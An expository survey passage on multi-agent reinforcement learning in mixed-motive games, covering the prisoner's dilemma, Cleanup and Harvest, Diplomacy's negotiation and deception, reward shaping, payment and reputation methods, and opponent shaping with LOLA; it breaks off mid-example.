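# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in mixed-motive games with negotiation and deception

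## Mixed-motive games and what it means for a method to carry over

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each receiving its own reward. Its best-known successes, in chess, Go and two-player poker, come from games in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two firms negotiating a contract both want a deal, but each wants terms that favor itself. Fishing crews on the same lake all want there to be fish next year, but each wants a bigger catch this year.

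Two-player games of pure competition are comparatively easy because, by the minimax theorem, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. In principle, neither player needs to adapt to the other, as Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. A player in a mixed-motive game can still guard against the worst case, but may give up most of the possible gains by doing so. How well a policy does depends on who the other players are and how they respond.

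Researchers have found several training methods that lead self-interested agents to cooperate in small mixed-motive games. It is much less clear whether these methods still work when each player has an enormous number of moves, bargains in open-ended language, and can lie. The board game Diplomacy has all of these features. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) called it an open question whether methods from simple dilemmas could scale up to Diplomacy.

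### Agents, rewards and learning

The standard model is the Markov game. At each step, all agents choose actions at the same time, and the current state and their combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) defines the game as a tuple $(S, A, R, P, \mu)$: the states, the actions open to each agent, one reward function per agent, the transition probabilities, and a distribution over starting states. The joint action space is the set of all combinations of actions the agents can take in one step. With 10 actions each, two agents have 100 joint actions and five have 100,000.

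A policy, written $\pi$, is an agent's rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities. Each agent tries to make its expected return as large as possible. The return is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J^j = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r^j_t\right]$$

Here $j$ labels the agent, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

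The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's average play in the same state. It is defined as $A^j(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q^j(s, \mathbf{a}) - V^j(s)$, where $V^j(s)$ is the return agent $j$ can expect from state $s$ if everyone follows their current policies, and $Q^j(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the return it can expect if the players take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ now and follow those policies afterwards. If an agent expects a return of 10 from a state and one action raises that to 12, the action has an advantage of 2. Policy-gradient methods, which most of the work on these games uses, make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

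In naive training, each agent applies such a method to its own reward and treats the others as a fixed part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so what worked against them earlier may stop working. The update also has no term for how the agent's current behavior affects what the others will learn. Self-play means training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. The term describes only the choice of opponents, so self-play can also be naive training. Piche and colleagues note that an agent trained only against its latest copy may play well against recent versions but badly against old ones, so they draw opponents from a store of earlier copies.

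### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if everyone does. The prisoner's dilemma is the textbook case. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and a common set of payoffs is this (the row player's comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
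| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. The literature separates two motives for defecting, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. Greed is the desire to gain by exploiting a cooperator (5 over 3), and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited (1 over 0). In the formal definition that Hughes and colleagues use, either motive is enough for a social dilemma, provided that mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than both mutual defection and being exploited.

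Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose the game goes on without end, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates collects 3 every round, for a return of $3/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that defects at once collects 5, and after that the best it can do against permanent defection is to defect as well, for 1 a round. Its return is $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation is at least as good when

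$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\gamma$, so $\gamma \ge 0.5$. At exactly 0.5, cooperation and defection are both worth 6. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, while at 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection 5.4. Delaying defection by a few rounds does not help, because the same comparison applies in whichever round the agent defects.

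The result depends entirely on the opponent's policy. Defection earns 5 a round forever against a player who always cooperates, so no discount factor makes cooperation worthwhile. If the opponent always defects, cooperating earns 1 less per round than defecting. Permanent mutual defection is therefore also stable, even between very patient players, and in practice naive training tends to converge to it.

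### Small test games

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is about as small as a test can be, with two players and four joint actions a round, and an agent can cooperate just by picking the action labelled as cooperation. In the grid-world games Cleanup and Harvest, cooperation is a pattern of behaviour that agents have to discover. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, ran both games with five agents. Each agent sees a small window of the grid around itself and has between 8 and 10 actions for moving, turning and firing, including one that fires a beam to fine another player. That makes at most 100,000 joint actions per step.

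In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only while a separate aquifer is clean enough. Waste builds up over time and slows regrowth, and each episode starts with waste just past the level at which nothing grows. Some agents have to leave the orchard to clean, while those who stay get the apples. In Harvest, the apples are already there, and agents must leave some unpicked so that more will grow. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster reimplementation with seven agents in both games, gives the regrowth probabilities for Harvest. An empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.025 per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains, and never if none do, so a patch stops producing apples permanently once the last one is taken.

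It isn't obvious which policies count as cooperative in games like these, so Hughes and colleagues constructed them for their 2018 paper by restricting what agents could do. They created cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking where apples were sparse, and defectors in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean. They then trained the agents and drew Schelling diagrams, which plot what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other agents cooperating. The diagrams showed that both games are social dilemmas. In their own versions of the games, Guo and colleagues found that the motive to defect in Cleanup was mainly greed, since at least three agents have to clean before apples grow and the others can benefit without cleaning. In the open form of Harvest they found fear, since a single over-harvester severely reduces everyone's returns.

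### The rules and size of Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each play one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres, and a power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Every power starts with three centres, except Russia with four, which leaves twelve unowned. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright; otherwise the survivors can agree on a draw.

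Each turn of Diplomacy starts with negotiation, which lasts 30 minutes on the first turn and 15 on later ones (Renegade Game Studios, *The Rules of Diplomacy*, 2023). Players may talk privately and say anything, and no spoken or written agreement is binding. Everyone then secretly writes orders for all their units, and the orders take effect simultaneously. The game involves no chance after the countries are allotted.

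All units are equally strong and only one fits in a province, so two units that head for the same place bounce off each other. A unit gains superior force when other units support it. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to the same province, so neither gets in. If France also orders its army in Marseilles to support the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the French army there has to defend itself, so its support fails and the armies bounce again. Germany could not have held France off without Italy's help. Most of the game works this way on a larger scale. Players can support another power's units as well as their own, so support is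 the main thing allies offer each other.

Full-press Diplomacy is the standard game with free private negotiation. No-press Diplomacy drops the messages and keeps everything else.

Anthony and colleagues replayed 21,831 human games of no-press Diplomacy and counted the legal orders. They estimated that each turn has between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal joint actions, with a median of about $10^{46}$ in the movement phases. Chess has fewer than 100 legal moves per turn. The Diplomacy figure counts combinations of orders across all seven players, and many of those combinations lead to the same position. Even so, a single player has far too many options to list. At the average of 26 possible orders per unit that Paquette and colleagues report, a power with ten units has about $10^{14}$ sets of orders to choose from.

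| Game | Players | Joint actions per turn | Messages | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 4 | None | Varies, 2 to 6 a round |
| Cleanup and Harvest (2018 versions) | 5 | Up to $10^5$ | None | Varies |
| No-press Diplomacy | 7 | $10^{21}$ to $10^{64}$ | None, though orders can serve as signals | Fixed |
| Full-press Diplomacy | 7 | $10^{21}$ to $10^{64}$ | Free and private | Fixed |

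### What changes besides size

Diplomacy has too many possible moves for an algorithm that compares every action with every reply. The number of moves also makes cooperation hard to recognise. A researcher can count defections in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Diplomacy has to use a proxy. Paquette and colleagues, for example, studied coalitions using the share of support orders that go to another power's units.

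With seven players, an alliance between two of them, such as France and Germany, is usually also directed against another player, and either ally may get a better offer next turn. In a two-player dilemma, a player can respond to defection by withholding cooperation from the only other player, but in a larger group the same response may hurt bystanders or let an uninvolved player win.

Players in mixed-motive games may also have to choose among cooperative outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious good result, which both players prefer to mutual defection. In Diplomacy, two neighbours may see several deals that would leave both better off than no deal, and disagree about which to take. *Introduction to Diplomacy* (Calhamer, 1975) describes a standard case from the opening. Russia normally takes Sweden on its second move, but Germany can prevent this and may give way only in return for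 something else, such as neutral zones along their common frontier. An agent that has learned only to cooperate still has to learn how to divide the gain. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule for this from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, which balances what each side gains over having no agreement.

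The type of private information differs across the larger games. In Diplomacy, everyone sees the whole board, but players can't see the others' conversations or the orders they are about to write. In item bargaining, the hidden information is often how much each side values the goods, and in hidden-role games it is which side a player is on.

Finally, messages in Diplomacy are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't itself change anyone's payoffs and they bind nobody. Kramár and colleagues stress that adding messages changes nothing else about the game, because players can still choose any legal order whatever they have said. A promise to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma leaves defection just as profitable as before. But where interests overlap, cheap talk can help players coordinate. If two allies both want to avoid a collision in Burgundy, each gains by announcing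 its move truthfully and by believing the other. Most Diplomacy messages probably fall between these cases, and a listener has to work out which kind it has received.

### Broken commitments, lies and deception

Broken commitments, lies and deception are easy to confuse. A speaker breaks a commitment by not making a move they said they would make, whether or not they intended to deceive. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. Deception is broader and includes any behaviour that leads another player to a false belief, to the deceiver's benefit.

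The Diplomacy rulebook contains an example in which a player lies, breaks a commitment and deceives another player all at once. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia but orders the army to stay, and Germany, believing Russia, wastes its moves on an advance that cannot succeed. Often a player does only one or two of these things. A player who promises a move in good faith, hears an hour later that the partner is planning an attack, and changes the order has broken a commitment without lying. Calhamer describes players who agree with everybody before the first move, even where the agreements conflict, and decide which ones to keep only while writing orders. Some of those promises are bound to be broken, but it is hard to say that any particular one was a lie when the player made it. A player can also lie without deceiving anyone, if nobody believes the lie, or deceive without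 lying, by making a true but selective remark or placing a fleet so that it seems to threaten the wrong neighbour.

Researchers can count broken commitments by comparing players' messages with their orders. Identifying a lie requires knowing what the speaker intended or believed at the time, and identifying deception requires knowing what the listener came to believe. An agent can therefore deceive often while breaking few commitments, or break many only because its plans changed.

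### Why Diplomacy has no total welfare to raise

Standard Diplomacy is constant-sum over its seven players, even though they form alliances. Under the scoring that Paquette and colleagues describe, the winner takes 34 points, or the players in a draw divide the 34 among themselves. No outcome is therefore better for everybody than any other, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma and Cleanup a group that learns to cooperate earns a higher total reward.

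Cooperation can still benefit some players, because they can gain while others lose. In a three-player game from Hughes and colleagues, each player picks one of two actions. If all three match, each gets 1/3; if one differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. The payoffs always add up to 1. Suppose the third player always repeats the same action. The other two do best if both choose the opposite action, which gives them 1/2 each, but if only one of them does so, that player gets nothing. This is a social dilemma of the fear kind, even though the game has no joint gains overall. Hughes and colleagues call it an alliance dilemma and found one in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games. The criterion was lenient, since only one of eleven fixed policies for the third player had to create the dilemma, but such situations are clearly not rare.

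Diplomacy's opening works in much this way. Two neighbours who divide the unclaimed centres amicably build up faster than two who collide over them, and Calhamer compares the benefit to gaining a tempo in chess. What they have gained is a lead over the other five. Cooperation in the standard game serves winning, and success there is no evidence that a method raises anyone's welfare in general. (A variant, *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), changes the scoring so that peace pays.)

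### Four tests

Whether a method has carried over from the small games to the large ones depends on four questions, and a method can do well on one and fail another.

1. Can the algorithm be run at that size? Exact calculation of the best reply is trivial in the prisoner's dilemma and hopeless in Diplomacy. A method may survive only in an approximate form, and the approximation may lose the part that produced cooperation.

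2. Do copies of the agent reach high joint payoffs when they play each other? In the prisoner's dilemma this means close to 3 each. In standard Diplomacy seven copies always share the same 34 points, so the question has to become whether agents that can cooperate gain over others at the table that cannot.

3. Does the agent resist exploitation, in which one player gains at the expense of another who goes on cooperating? An agent that cooperates unconditionally reaches 3 per round with its own copy and 0 against a defector. Piche and colleagues count an agent as robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other side is not. One demanding check is to freeze the agent and train an opponent against it. Permanent defection resists exploitation perfectly, of course, which is why this question is of little use without the one about joint payoffs.

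4. Does the agent work with unfamiliar agents and with people? Cross-play, which means testing an agent with partners it was not trained with, is the usual way to find out. Agents trained only with their own copies can settle on conventions that nobody else shares. No-press Diplomacy leaves plenty of room for this, because players there signal through their orders, sometimes through deliberately impossible ones, and an outsider may read the same order as a mistake or a threat.

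## Changed rewards, payments and reputation in grid-world dilemmas

When Guo and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup, rewarding each only for the apples it collected, the group ended up earning nothing. The most direct remedy is to keep the learning algorithm but change the reward it maximizes. For example, an agent might lose reward when it gets ahead of the others, or receive a share of what they earn. Researchers still judge the outcome by the original reward, the apples, so a method can't succeed just by adding bonuses.

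### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues took their version of this idea from behavioural economics, where Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion explains how people behave in laboratory games about dividing money. An agent's utility is its own reward minus two penalties:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha E_i - \beta G_i$$

$E_i$, loosely called envy, is the average amount by which the other agents are ahead of agent $i$, counting zero for any agent that is not ahead. $G_i$, or guilt, is the average amount by which agent $i$ is ahead of the others, counting zero for any agent it is not ahead of. The weights that worked best in the 2018 experiments were $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

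Suppose three agents have earned 6, 3 and 0. Envy and guilt are each averaged over the two other agents, so every point behind one of them lowers an agent's utility by 2.5, and every point ahead lowers it by 0.025. The top agent is ahead by 3 and by 6, so it loses 0.225 and ends at 5.775. The middle agent loses 7.5 to envy and 0.075 to guilt and ends at −4.575. The bottom agent is behind by 6 and by 3 and ends at −22.5. The agents also have a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from its user's reward and 50 from the target's. If the bottom agent fines the top agent, the rewards become −44, 3 and −1, and the bottom agent's utility rises to about −12.1. Envy therefore gives an agent a reason to punish whoever is ahead, even when this reduces its own reward.

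Agents in a grid world receive rewards at different times, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Instead, the agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for gradually less. Every agent sees every other agent's total at every step. This is a strong assumption because it requires each agent to know what an outcome is worth to the others, as well as what they did.

Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, and envy in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents came to include two that cleaned regularly, while envy did not help. Cleaning grows apples for the others and so directly reduces guilt, but fining somebody doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement. A single envious agent among five was enough to stop over-harvesting by fining those who took too much, but the fines destroyed a large part of what the group had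 saved. In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties, which supports their view that inequity aversion works as an early warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

Guilt did poorly on the exploitation test. It worked only when almost every agent in the population was guilty, and Hughes and colleagues call guilty agents "quite exploitable".

### Rewarding influence

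Agents may be able to coordinate without seeing each other's rewards at all. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for changing what others do. For agent $k$, the bonus at each step is

$$c^k_t = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j_t \mid a^k_t, s^j_t)\;\|\;p(a^j_t \mid s^j_t)\,\right]$$

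The first distribution is how agent $j$ acts given what $k$ actually did. The second is how $j$ would act on average over everything $k$ might have done. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are and is zero if they are identical, as they are when $j$ ignores $k$. Suppose $j$ heads north with probability 0.9 when $k$ moves and 0.1 when $k$ stays still, and $k$ does each half the time. The average probability is 0.5, and the bonus is about 0.37.

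The first version of the method took these probabilities directly from the other agents' policies during training. A later version needed only their visible actions. Each agent trained a network to predict what the others would do next, used it to estimate how they would have reacted to a different action, and received the bonus only for agents within its view. In both Cleanup and Harvest, the influence agents earned more than inequity-averse agents had, though Jaques and colleagues report each method at its best settings over five random seeds. In one Cleanup run, the influencing agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so another agent that couldn't see the apple could infer from the movement that one was there.

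They also added a message channel, in which agents sent symbols with no fixed meaning. Self-interested agents usually fail to learn to use such cheap talk. The bonus applied only to the choice of message. Listeners' actions were still trained on apples alone, so a listener had no reason to react to a message unless it was useful. Agents that reacted more to messages earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the formula rewards any change in the listener's behaviour, including one produced by a lie. Jaques and colleagues point out that lying brought no advantage in their experiments because the agents met repeatedly and an unreliable speaker would lose its influence. They add that this may not hold in a single encounter.

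### Caring about others' rewards

Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. In the form that Guo and colleagues use, an agent compares its reward $r_i$ with the average reward of the others, $\bar r_{-i}$, and expresses the ratio as an angle:

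$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,|\theta^{SVO} - \theta(R)|$$

Each agent has a target angle, $\theta^{SVO}$, and loses reward for missing it. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° is altruistic. An agent that earns 3 while the others average 1 is at about 18°, so it falls about 27° short of a 45° target. Calculating the angle requires the others' rewards, as inequity aversion does.

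A simpler approach is to add up everyone's rewards and train every agent on the total. There are settings in between, in which each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

With seven agents and $s = 1/4$, another agent's apple counts half as much as an agent's own. At $s = 1/7$, all apples count equally, which is the same as training on the total up to a constant factor. Guo and colleagues report the following returns for seven agents in Cleanup and the open form of Harvest.

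| Training reward | Cleanup | Harvest (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 | 67 |
| Others' apples count a quarter | 1,260 | 70 |
| Others' apples count half | 1,780 | 283 |
| Others' apples count three quarters | 1,310 | 393 |
| All apples count equally | 970 | 420 |
| Value orientation, target 45° | 51 | 68 |
| Value orientation, target 90° | 1,411 | 255 |

Training agents to equalize rewards achieved very little in either game, perhaps because agents that all collect almost nothing already have equal rewards. Full sharing was best in Harvest, but in Cleanup it did worse than counting others' apples at half. Guo and colleagues attribute this to two familiar problems with shared rewards. An agent can't easily tell which of its actions contributed to the total, and it can collect its share while the others do the cleaning. The Cleanup results vary a lot between runs (the standard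 deviation is 340 for the 1,780 result and 410 for the 1,310 result), so the exact ranking is uncertain, but it seems clear that the right amount of sharing depends on the game. Altruism can also waste apples in Harvest, where agents sometimes leave them for others and nobody picks them.

Hughes and colleagues raise further objections to summed rewards. Telling who earned what gets harder as the group grows, and in realistic settings the others' rewards may be private. Agents trained on the total also come to depend on partners who pursue it, and a later section describes how other agents exploited language models trained this way.

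### Paying other agents

An agent can pay others to behave differently instead of caring about them. Yang and colleagues introduced one such method, Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), in 2020. Each agent learns a function that sets payments to the others based on what they have just done, so it has to observe their actions but not their rewards. A payment only works if it outweighs what the recipient gains by defecting.

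An incentive that sustains cooperation can become too small when the gain from defecting grows. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly for MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value $x$. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a token worth 1 is enough, because two cooperators each receive two tokens' worth, for a total of 5, while a lone defector loses one and ends up with 4. If all the payoffs are ten times larger, cooperators get 32 and the defector gets 49, so defecting is again the better choice even though the strategic situation is the same. LIO had this weakness too, even though it learns its payments. It reached high cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma but lost much of it when the researchers rescaled the payoffs.

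Inequity aversion failed in their prisoner's dilemma at either scale, probably because it leaves greed almost unchanged and makes fear much stronger. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the formula still gives a lone defector 4.75, well above the 3 for cooperating, while the exploited player's payoff drops from 0 to −25. The game also has no fining beam, through which envy could have helped. Guilt would remove the temptation to defect only if $\beta$ were at least 0.4.

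The alternative that Altmann and colleagues propose, DRIVE, sets the payments from differences in reward:

1. An agent whose last step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus the number it received.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

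In the prisoner's dilemma, a repeated defector reports 5 and the cooperator replies with 0 − 5 = −5. This swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 5. Cooperation is then better whether the other player cooperates (3 against 0) or defects (5 against 1), and multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change that.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Harvest with 12 agents, and in the Coin game, where an agent earns 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then made the rewards grow, shrink, jump or oscillate during training. DRIVE sustained cooperation, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero, while MATE deteriorated in every case but one. However,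 each change applied equally to all agents, so the experiments don't show what happens when only one agent's stakes rise. DRIVE also depends on honest reports. A neighbour that understates its average can impose a penalty on an agent that did nothing wrong, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

### Reputation in larger groups

In a large population, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, so it needs some way to learn how a partner has treated others. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with COOPER, a method in which every agent keeps a reputation score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before each encounter, an agent combines its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network, which the paper calls gossip. It then chooses an action based on its partner's score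 and its own standing, and afterwards updates the partner's score using their last two encounters. Agents need to see their neighbours' scores and their partners' actions, but not their rewards. They learn the scoring and the policy together from the ordinary reward, without a built-in rule that cooperation deserves a high score.

The main test was a donation game, in which one agent can give up 0.3 of its reward to give another 0.5. On scale-free networks, where a few agents have many links and most have few, ten agents reached a cooperation ratio of 0.726. With the same number of training steps, the ratio was 0.398 for 30 agents and 0.336 for 60, even though longer episodes ensured that each pair still met about five times. Song and colleagues speculate that gossip travels too slowly in the larger groups, so scores take longer to converge. The average distance between two agents rises from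 about 1.6 links with 10 agents to 2.5 with 30 and 3 with 60. The larger groups might also simply need more training. COOPER still did better than the comparison methods at every size.

Starting ten agents with perfect reputations instead of neutral ones cut cooperation to 0.38, about as much as tripling the population did. In a preliminary experiment that let agents manipulate the scores they passed on, cooperation fell to 0.47.

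Agents can also learn very odd scoring rules. In fully connected groups, they learned to lower a partner's score by about 1 after cooperation and raise it by about 1 after defection, so a newcomer that helped one of them would damage its own reputation. Two agents using this rule cooperate in one encounter and defect in the next. Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is stable because an agent that defects out of turn gains 0.5 and then loses 0.3, for the same total of 0.2 it would have earned by conforming. But an agent that discounts later rewards at all would do slightly better by deviating.

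### Unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a benchmark that Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, tests whether agents trained together in a game still cooperate when placed with agents they did not meet in training. Guo and colleagues report that running these games takes over 1,000 processors. In a 2023 contest based on the benchmark, all the academic entrants reduced the image of each grid square to a single pixel.

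Agents that cooperate well with each other can fail badly with a new agent that doesn't share their restraint. In the open form of Harvest, Guo and colleagues placed one agent trained on its own reward among agents trained on the group's total reward. It did a lot of damage by taking the last apples, which the others had learned to leave. In a version with two separate rooms, comparable damage required more than one defector.

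Training with a variety of partners may help agents deal with new ones. In two mixed-motive games, McKee and colleagues found signs that agents from populations with mixed value orientations learned more general and more successful policies than agents from uniform populations. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still describes how diversity helps agents deal with new partners as under-explored. COOPER did well among agents that followed fixed rules, including a group that would have defected without it, but it learned its policy while playing with them. This tests adaptation through further training, and an agent that plays only one game with strangers has much less time to adapt.

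### The requirements of a negotiation game

None of these experiments involved Diplomacy or bargaining in words, so any argument for or against using the methods in those settings must rest on what their formulas require.

Summed rewards give an agent nothing to learn from in standard Diplomacy, where the total is always 34 points. Partial sharing fares no better. If each player keeps a share $s$ of its own points and divides the rest among the other six, its utility is

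$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{6}(34 - r_i)$$

At $s = 1/4$, this equals $r_i/8 + 4.25$. A player that maximizes it has the same preferences as a selfish player, but a weaker reward signal. Value orientation also reduces to a preference about one's own score, because that score determines the others' average. An agent with a target of 90° would come closest to it by losing. Inequity aversion would at least change how the game is played, since envious players would have a reason to attack the leader. That might resemble the alliances people form against a leader, but none of these studies tested it. Two allies could also pool their points and gain at the expense of the other five, but they would need a way to decide whom to pool with and when to stop, which none of these methods provides.

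Bargaining over goods can often raise the players' total value, because one side may value an item more than the other does. But these values are usually private, so inequity aversion, value orientation and DRIVE would all have to rely on what the other side reports, and a negotiator can gain by misreporting. Even honest reports may not be comparable. If one player rates an outcome at 10 and the other at 100, the formulas for envy and guilt treat the second player as far better off, though the two may be using different scales.

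Payments are also hard to use in Diplomacy, because players have no points to hand over during the game. They can offer support or give up a supply centre, but usually as part of a promise about later turns, which is cheap talk unless an agreement binds the players.

The influence bonus needs neither visible rewards nor a common reward scale, so in that respect it seems the easiest of these methods to apply to other games. In Diplomacy, however, a power with ten units has about $10^{14}$ sets of orders. The bonus compares probabilities over another player's actions, so it would have to be calculated unit by unit or from samples. It would also reward a message that tricks an ally into leaving a border undefended. Jaques and colleagues relied on liars losing influence over time, but that is weak protection if the lie decides the game.

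The number of players would be less of a problem for a reputation system in Diplomacy, since there are only seven and any two can talk directly. False reports would be a bigger problem. A player who wants France isolated has a strong incentive to tell Germany that France breaks its promises, and manipulated scores caused COOPER's drop from 0.726 to 0.47 in a far simpler game.

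## Opponent shaping in small games

Opponent shaping changes an agent's learning rule but not its reward, so that the agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other players learn. If this works, selfish agents can learn to cooperate because doing so increases their own reward, without built-in guilt, payments or a share in each other's rewards.

### Why naive learners defect

Sandholm and Crites found in 1996 that naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma tend to end up defecting against each other. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that policy-gradient methods fail in the same way, even under very favourable conditions. Its agents remember only the previous round, so a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the round before. With so few parameters,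 the researchers could calculate gradients exactly. They also set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.96, high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and the exploited player −3. Over 50 training runs, the naive learners averaged −1.98 per round.

With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so it raises the player's return only if it makes the other player more likely to cooperate later. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability $x$ after cooperation and $y$ after defection. Counting only the effect on the next round, cooperating now changes an agent's return by $2\gamma(x-y)-1$. At $\gamma = 0.96$, this is positive only if $x$ exceeds $y$ by more than 0.52. Agents with random starting policies rarely respond to each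 other that strongly, so the gradient pushes both toward defection. The gradient doesn't make them more responsive either. Answering cooperation with cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and the benefit would come from the other player learning that cooperation raises its return, which naive training doesn't account for.

### Looking one learning step ahead

LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, adds this missing benefit to the update. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ the players' expected returns. A naive learner changes $\theta^1$ to increase $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. A LOLA agent increases the return it expects after the opponent has taken one naive learning step:

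$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the opponent's step size. If the step is small, a first-order approximation is enough. The opponent's step then changes the agent's return by about

$$\left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^T \Delta\theta^2$$

The agent adds this change to its current return and differentiates the total with respect to its own parameters, treating $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ as a constant. With its own step size $\delta$, the update is

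$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^T \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how a change in the opponent's policy would affect the agent's return, and the mixed second derivative measures how a change in the agent's policy would affect the opponent's learning update.

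A two-round example shows why this leads to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The opponent cooperates in the first round with probability 0.5. In the second round, the agent cooperates with probability $p$ if the opponent cooperated and $q$ if it defected. Both $p$ and $q$ start at 0.5, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The naive gradient is −0.45 for both $p$ and $q$, because cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, each case occurs half the time, and second-round payoffs are multiplied by $\gamma$.

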